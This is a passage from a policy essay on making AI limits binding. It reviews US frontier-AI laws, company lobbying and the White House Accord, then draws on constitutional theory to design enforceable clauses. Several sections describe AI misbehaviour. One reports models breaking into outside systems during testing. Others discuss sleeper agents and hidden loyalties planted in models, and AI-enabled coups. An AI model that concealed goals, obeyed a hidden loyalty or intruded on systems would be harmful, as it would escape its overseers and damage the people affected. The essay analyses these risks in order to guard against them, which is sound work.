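Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law a year later. It dropped the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk, along with the audits and the shutdown requirement. New York's legislature had passed a similar ban in its RAISE Act, but Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it only after its sponsors accepted changes that removed the ban and brought the act closer to California's law. Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster describes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) as the first state law to require audits of large frontier developers.

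| Law | Main duties | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report critical incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | The attorney general, and employees whose rights the company breaches |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The attorney general |
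| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with annual independent audits from 2028 | The state |

Under California's SB 53, a developer that ignores its own published framework breaks the law. This is the law's most important provision, given that companies have abandoned their promises to pause. But the developer still writes the framework and may change it, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. SB 53 was already in force when Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, and it did not prevent the withdrawal.

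These laws impose duties on companies, not on the people who lead them. The fines are also small. The maximum is $1 million for a violation in California and for a first violation in New York. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or $1 million about every eight minutes. SB 1047 would have allowed a penalty of $100 million for a developer that had spent $1 billion on computing for a model. Publicity after a breach is probably the main deterrent in the laws that passed.

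Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before it passed. OpenAI was less supportive. In August 2025 it asked Newsom to treat developers as complying with California's rules if they had signed up to similar federal or European ones. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, helped fund a political committee that campaigned against Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor in the New York State Assembly, while Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group. In its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute found that reassuring public statements from the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI did not match their companies' stance on legislation.

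### Companies that ask for regulation

OpenAI then changed its position. In August 2026 it asked California to amend SB 53 to require developers to promptly notify any organisation whose systems a model broke into during testing. Fortune (2026) described the request as a break with the assumption that companies always prefer fewer rules. On 9 September Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, went further and called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation" in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He conceded that the leading laboratories "largely set their own rules" for managing the gravest risks.

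The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that OpenAI requested common tests, independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for models that act against their developers' intentions, and a compulsory check for such behaviour before deployment. OpenAI also endorsed four California bills, on subjects ranging from AI auditors to the screening of synthetic DNA orders. Lehane admitted that the company had previously declined to endorse some of them, and said it changed its position because of the recent jump in capabilities. Newsom signed two of the four that month.

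OpenAI's endorsements of the California bills are a better sign of sincerity than its call for federal law. The California bills had passed the legislature and needed only a signature, whereas Congress was at an impasse and President Trump opposed legislation. A company risks little by asking for a law it does not expect to get. The Star's *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) also notes that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, after incidents in which its models had entered outside systems. The planned sale and the incidents gave OpenAI a commercial reason to look responsible, but that does not make its proposals bad.

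In June, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework for regulating AI. In a detailed markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* points out that the official evaluator could not block a model's deployment. OpenAI could release a model even if the evaluator found it dangerous.

By July the heads of the three leading developers had each published a plan, which Axios compared with existing regulators.

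| Proposer | Closest existing body | Power over a release |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | The Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft | A federal agency could block a model from the first day |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | FINRA, a body that American brokers fund and the government oversees | Reviews would start as voluntary and might become a condition of selling the model |
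| Sam Altman, OpenAI | The International Atomic Energy Agency | An American-led forum would certify companies and countries, with access to models and markets as leverage |

Amodei's plan would bind his own company most tightly, because officials could overrule him immediately. The company's leaders had just withdrawn their own promise to pause, but the plan is consistent with their argument that a limit should apply to every developer at once.

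Critics suspect all three of wanting rules to protect them from competitors. Large companies already employ the lawyers and engineers needed for certification, and start-ups do not. Lehane answers that the duties should fall only on the handful of laboratories with the most capable systems. That would spare most small companies, but not one about to catch up with the leaders, which is the competitor they have most reason to fear. Letting a regulator block the leaders' own models would do more to address the suspicion, since it could hurt them more than their rivals.

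### "Morally binding"

The federal government chose a voluntary agreement instead. On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed commitments with Trump, widely known as the White House Accord. Duball reports that the companies agreed to monitor their models' abilities and alignment, to give the staff who oversee the models enough authority to stop them from breaking into other systems, to accept independent audits, and to have an independent board committee review progress.

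These terms are aimed at the right people, since a board committee and an outside auditor could both learn things that a chief executive would rather keep quiet. But the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". He named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as the agencies that would deal with bad actors. Duball notes that he did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public about their practices and would be the natural body to pursue a signatory that broke the agreement.

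On 3 December the White House added deadlines, according to Reuters. The companies are to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Deadlines make it easier to see who has failed to comply, which is an improvement on the commitments of 2023. But there is no stated consequence for a company that misses one. A government that depends on these companies for its military and economic plans may also be reluctant to embarrass them.

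For now, the signatories can face heavier consequences from private lawsuits than under the Accord. OpenAI faces a class action in California over the Hugging Face incident, under a state law against unauthorised access to computers. The plaintiffs argue that OpenAI cannot avoid liability by saying its models acted autonomously. If a court agrees, it can order the company to pay even if nobody there intended the break-in.

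## What makes a safeguard hold against the party it binds?

A court can make OpenAI pay damages because OpenAI has no army, but a government commands the police and soldiers who would have to enforce a judgment against it. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes concluded in 1651 that no law can bind a sovereign, because a sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him.

*Parchment and Politics* (Levinson, 2011) asks why constitutions work at all if Hobbes was right that agreements don't bind anyone without force behind them. Lawyers usually answer that courts enforce constitutions, but judges have no troops, so this doesn't explain why a president obeys them. American presidents mostly do obey judges, and even popular ones leave office when their terms end.

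### Why the strong sometimes obey

Part of Levinson's answer is that a written rule helps people coordinate. It has no force of its own, but it gives those who could resist a breach a common moment to do so. Suppose a president whose term has ended orders ten army commanders to keep him in power. He can replace three who refuse, but not four. Each commander would like to refuse, but only if at least three others will too, since otherwise she loses her post for nothing. If the constitution ends his term at noon on 20 January, all ten see the breach at the same moment, and each can expect the others to see it. If it required him to leave "within a reasonable time", some would think he still had a few weeks, and a commander who disagreed couldn't count on three colleagues to join her.

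Coordination works best where little is at stake. Nobody disputes the minimum age for a president or the number of senators per state. On questions that matter more, Levinson finds that the American constitution is vague, or that officials and judges read it as if it were. Powerful people will give up the convenience of a clear rule if following it would hurt their interests enough.

People also defend a rule once they have built careers around it. When the Supreme Court required electoral districts of equal population in the 1960s, politicians whose seats were at risk attacked the decision. The politicians who won the redrawn seats then had reason to defend it. But such support takes years to develop, so it does little for a new limit. It also protects bad rules as well as good ones. Levinson expects lasting constitutional rules to become less useful and harder to change, and gives the US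 Senate as an example. A ban on secret surveillance may never attract such support, because most of the people it protects will never know they needed it.

Even people who lose under a rule may prefer it to a fight. Many opponents of the US constitution accepted it within a few years, largely because they thought a bad law was better than none, and in 1800 a coalition that included them won the presidency. Such acceptance lasts only while the losers expect to win something they care about. For about thirty years before 1850, the slave states relied on an understanding that slave and free states would have equal numbers in the Senate, so that each side could block the other. Southern politicians trusted this arrangement more than any written right to own slaves. But the North's population grew much faster, California's admission as a free state gave the free states a majority in the Senate,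 and there was no suitable territory left for new slave states. After the election of 1860, the South decided that it would lose less by leaving than by staying. The arrangement protected a great evil, but a shift in power could undo a good safeguard in the same way.

Levinson also suggests that a procedure often outlasts a ban because it gives the parties it binds something in return, while a ban on a single act gives them nothing. For example, a divided university department may accept an appointments committee even when most members dislike a particular choice, because each faction expects to get some of the posts and nobody wants to fight over every one.

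Josh Chafetz, another law professor, replied that Levinson had overlooked morality, and that officials obey partly because they feel they ought to. Many officials surely do, but a conscientious person may think something else matters more, as Abraham Lincoln did when he put saving the Union ahead of the constitutional limits on his power.

### Five questions for anyone drafting a limit

If a limit holds because other people can notice a breach, agree that it is one and make it expensive, anyone drafting a limit should be able to answer five questions:

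1. Who will detect a breach?
2. Who decides whether it is one?
3. Who can act on that decision?
4. What does a breach cost the party that commits it?
5. Does that cost grow as the party becomes more powerful?

A weak clause in an AI company's contract to supply a model to an intelligence agency might read: "The Agency will not use the Model for unlawful mass surveillance of Americans."

A stronger version might read: "The Agency will not use the Model to build profiles of more than 100 people in the United States in any month unless a court has approved each name. This applies to purchased records as well as collected ones. The cloud host will log all such work and send the log to the Agency's inspector general and to an outside reviewer with security clearance. Either may refer a suspected breach to three retired judges, who will rule within 14 days. If they find a breach, the host will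 suspend all bulk analysis of personal records for a year and inform the congressional intelligence committees."

| Question | Weak clause | Strong clause |
|---|---|---|
| Who detects? | An insider who is willing to speak up | Two reviewers with access to the host's log |
| Who decides? | In practice, the agency's own lawyers | Three judges: one chosen by each side, and a third by those two |
| Who can act? | The company, if it hears of the breach and dares to cancel | The host, which runs the system |
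| What does a breach cost? | Perhaps some embarrassment | A year without bulk analysis, and questions from Congress |
| Does the cost grow? | No | Yes, while the agency has no substitute |

The figure of 100 is arbitrary, as is noon on 20 January, when a US president's term ends. But a number makes it much easier for reviewers and judges to agree on whether the agency has crossed the threshold.

Suspension has an advantage over a fixed fine because the penalty grows with the value of the suspended work. Suppose lawful bulk analysis is worth $10 million a year to the agency, forbidden profiling would add $3 million, and the reviewers catch half of all breaches. A $10 million fine has an expected cost of $5 million, which is enough to deter the agency. If better models make both activities ten times as valuable, the agency would gain $30 million from profiling and still expect to pay only $5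 million. A year's suspension of its bulk analysis would now cost it $100 million if caught, or $50 million on average, so it would still be deterred.

But suppose a rival company's model could replace 80 percent of what the agency loses. The suspension would then cost the agency only $20 million, or $10 million on average, and profiling would pay. The clause therefore works properly only if every supplier's contract contains it, which is a practical reason to put it in a statute.

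The judges will also be harder to abolish if the agency needs them. They could also hear the agency's complaints against the company, including any about the secret model changes the Pentagon fears Anthropic might make. The agency would then lose a remedy of its own if it abolished the judges.

Even the strong clause depends on people whom a government can pressure. A president could dismiss the inspector general, restrict access to the log or threaten the host's other contracts. But he would probably have to do several of these while the reviewer, the judges and some members of Congress were watching. That would give them a clear occasion to resist together, which is about the most a contract can do.

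### When a leader no longer needs people

Levinson's explanations all assume that a leader needs other people's cooperation, but advanced AI could reduce that need. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups defines them as illegitimate seizures of control over a state by one person or a small group using advanced AI. It describes three ways the risk could arise. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only them, in which case the president in the earlier example would no longer need his ten commanders. Somebody could build hidden loyalties into systems that others trust. Or a few people could keep the most powerful systems to themselves.

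This is a forecast, because no army has yet replaced its soldiers with such systems. The study proposes several safeguards to put in place before any army does.

Rules on internal use would make a company's models refuse to help its own staff bypass security or insert hidden loyalties. Such rules exist only in part. They need models that refuse reliably and reviewers who can spot a pattern across many sessions, because single requests may look innocent. For instance, finding a software flaw to fix it is much the same work as finding one to exploit. The rules fail if an insider can use a version of the model that doesn't follow them. Engineers routinely retrain models for research, and each retraining could produce such a version.

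Audits for hidden loyalties are still at the research stage. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that conceal a goal until they can act on it, but a well-hidden one may be very difficult to find. Auditors would need the model, its training data, its training code and the history of changes to that code. They could also record a digital fingerprint, a short string calculated from the model's weights that would change if anyone altered them. An army could then check that it was running the model the auditors had examined. The fingerprint would not reveal a loyalty the auditors had missed. If one company were far ahead, outsiders might not understand its methods, and any AI systems it lent them for the audit might share the hidden loyalty.

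Sharing capabilities among several parties needs little new technology beyond secure access and monitoring, and companies already share some capabilities by selling access. Choosing who gets what is harder, because sharing too little leaves one group with an overwhelming advantage and sharing too much could arm terrorists. Forethought would share strategic planning abilities widely, give hacking abilities first to people who protect critical systems, and have several government bodies oversee weapons research.

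Governments can also buy from several suppliers, as the Pentagon did in 2025 when it made agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. This is a safeguard only if the suppliers' systems are independent. If four manufacturers all used one company's AI to design their weapons, a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all four.

A government that uses several suppliers is safer if one turns out to be disloyal, but it can also more easily drop one that insists on a limit. This makes it harder for any one supplier to restrain the government.

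### Making abuse impossible, or ruinous

Patell and Guest's most ambitious idea for reassuring America's rivals is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that would make the feared act extremely difficult or impossible later. For example, the United States might ensure that its AI systems lack the ability to overpower another country or always refuse to use it.

Developers can't yet guarantee to rivals that their models will refuse to design weapons. They can't make models refuse reliably, and rivals would also need proof that there was no unrestricted model in a secret data centre. A model that refuses to design weapons might still make the scientific discoveries behind one, or help build a successor that doesn't refuse. To prevent the latter, each generation of models would have to refuse to build a successor without the same guarantee.

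A more modest option is for model specifications, such as Claude's constitution, to require respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter. Developers could add this rule now, but models sometimes break such rules, and anyone who holds a model's weights can cheaply undo much of the training that instills them. Patell and Guest therefore suggest a public process for changing the specification, along with audits whenever anyone removes the rule. These steps would not stop a determined government, but they would make a change harder to hide.

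States have little experience of escrow, a deposit that they would forfeit by breaking a promise. One weakness is that a state due to get its deposit back in ten years can behave well until then and attack afterwards. Patell and Guest's most practical solution is for the United States to keep a large number of AI chips in another country. It could use them remotely for as long as it liked, so it would not need them back, and the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise.

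Chips are probably a better deposit than money if AI makes the depositor much richer, because chips would remain useful. But the United States might build so many more at home that losing the deposit would matter little, or it might take the chips back by force. To prevent that, the host would have to destroy them as soon as it saw an attack begin.

Automatic degradation would punish a breach without anyone having to decide to. In Patell and Guest's simplest example, a system that detected an American first strike would automatically cut power to crucial American military data centres. No such system exists. It would need sensors that neither side could fool, because an enemy could fake the signal to disarm the United States, and an American leader planning an attack would want to suppress it. The United States could also get around the system by building new data centres that weren't connected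 to it.

The nearest precedent that Patell and Guest found is a legal one. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, any participant could complain to the UN Security Council of a serious breach. Sanctions would then return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned automatically on paper. But other states still had to enforce them, and Russia and China refused to recognise them.

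### Who controls a model that refuses orders?

Unlike a soldier who refuses an order out of conscience, a model refuses because of its training. If an army relied on a million copies of one model, the model's developer could in effect veto an operation, which no individual soldier can do. Judge Katsas's worry that an overly constrained model could fail during an operation is a version of this objection. The objection is sound, especially when the developer alone writes the rules. It would be weaker if a legislature set the main prohibitions, the developer published the rest, and the customer and independent groups tested each model before anyone relied on it.

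An escape clause could also help, but an abuser would try to use it. Under such a clause, a model might carry out an order it would otherwise refuse if both the defense secretary and a judge approved, so the developer would no longer make the final decision. A president who had appointed one of the two and could frighten the other would control the override.

The surveillance clause needs an exception too, because a terrorist plot may involve more than 100 suspects. The contract might let the agency exceed the limit for 72 hours if its director sent the reviewers a signed statement. Without a cap on emergencies, the agency could declare a new one every three days, so the contract might require a court to approve any after the second in a year.

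Patell and Guest see the same difficulty with automatic degradation. A dominant state may force anyone who can stop the punishment to do so, but if nobody can stop it, a false alarm could disarm a country.

### When a strong limit is a mistake

The harder a limit is to remove, the longer a mistake in it will last. Patell and Guest warn that a method for passing rules down to every future generation of AI could preserve bad or malicious rules just as well as good ones. It would also stop developers from correcting a model's goals, and many safety researchers consider that ability an essential protection against accidents.

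An expiry date on a safeguard gives people a chance to correct mistakes. Jefferson proposed that constitutions last nineteen years, which is also the average lifespan of national constitutions written since 1789, according to figures that Levinson cites. But with an expiry date, the bound party also knows how long it must wait for the safeguard to end, and it may be much stronger by then.

It is often better to put an end date on the power rather than on the limit. The Sedition Act did little lasting damage to the American press partly because Congress had given it an end date. In the surveillance contract, the agency's access to the model could end after three years. The agency would then have to ask for more access, and the limit would still apply. This won't work if the agency has its own model by then.

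### The cost of waiting

Leaders who doubt that a limit is necessary may prefer to wait for clearer evidence of danger. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments may be unable to impose one by then. The limit that Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses is an international ban on the largest training runs, with AI chips gathered in data centres that inspectors can monitor. He lists fifteen developments that could make such a ban impractical and judges five of them almost impossible to reverse.

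Progress in training methods is one obstacle that is hard to reverse. The computing needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year, depending on the estimate. At the slowest rate, a training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 in five years. At the fastest, it would take about 28 in two years, and inspectors would have little hope of finding them all. The creation of a dangerous model would also be hard to reverse, since a government could not prove to its rivals that it had deleted every copy. Other obstacles are easier to reverse, such as lobbying by AI companies or a state's refusal to admit inspectors.

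Nobody knows how far these trends can go before it is too late, so Barnett recommends some relatively cheap measures now, including chips that report their location and controls to keep chip manufacturing in few places. Because he doesn't ask governments to halt AI development yet, his case should appeal even to people who think a halt is unjustified today but might want one later. But people can use an unknown deadline to justify almost any urgent measure, which weakens his case.

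If Barnett's measures put most AI chips in a few monitored data centres, the chips will be easier to find, both for inspectors and for a leader who wants to seize them. For a similar reason, Forethought warns against bringing AI development into a single national project. The two proposals are compatible, because several companies can share the monitored data centres, but whoever can switch off the chips will have great power over all of those companies. The monitoring body would therefore need safeguards of its own, and its designers should have to answer the same five questions.

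Leaders will accept an early limit more readily if it is temporary, but by the time it comes up for renewal, the government or company it binds may no longer need anyone's consent. It would be safer for the limit to continue until another body, such as a legislature, agreed to lift it. That body could still correct a mistake, but only while it remained independent of the party it was supposed to restrain.
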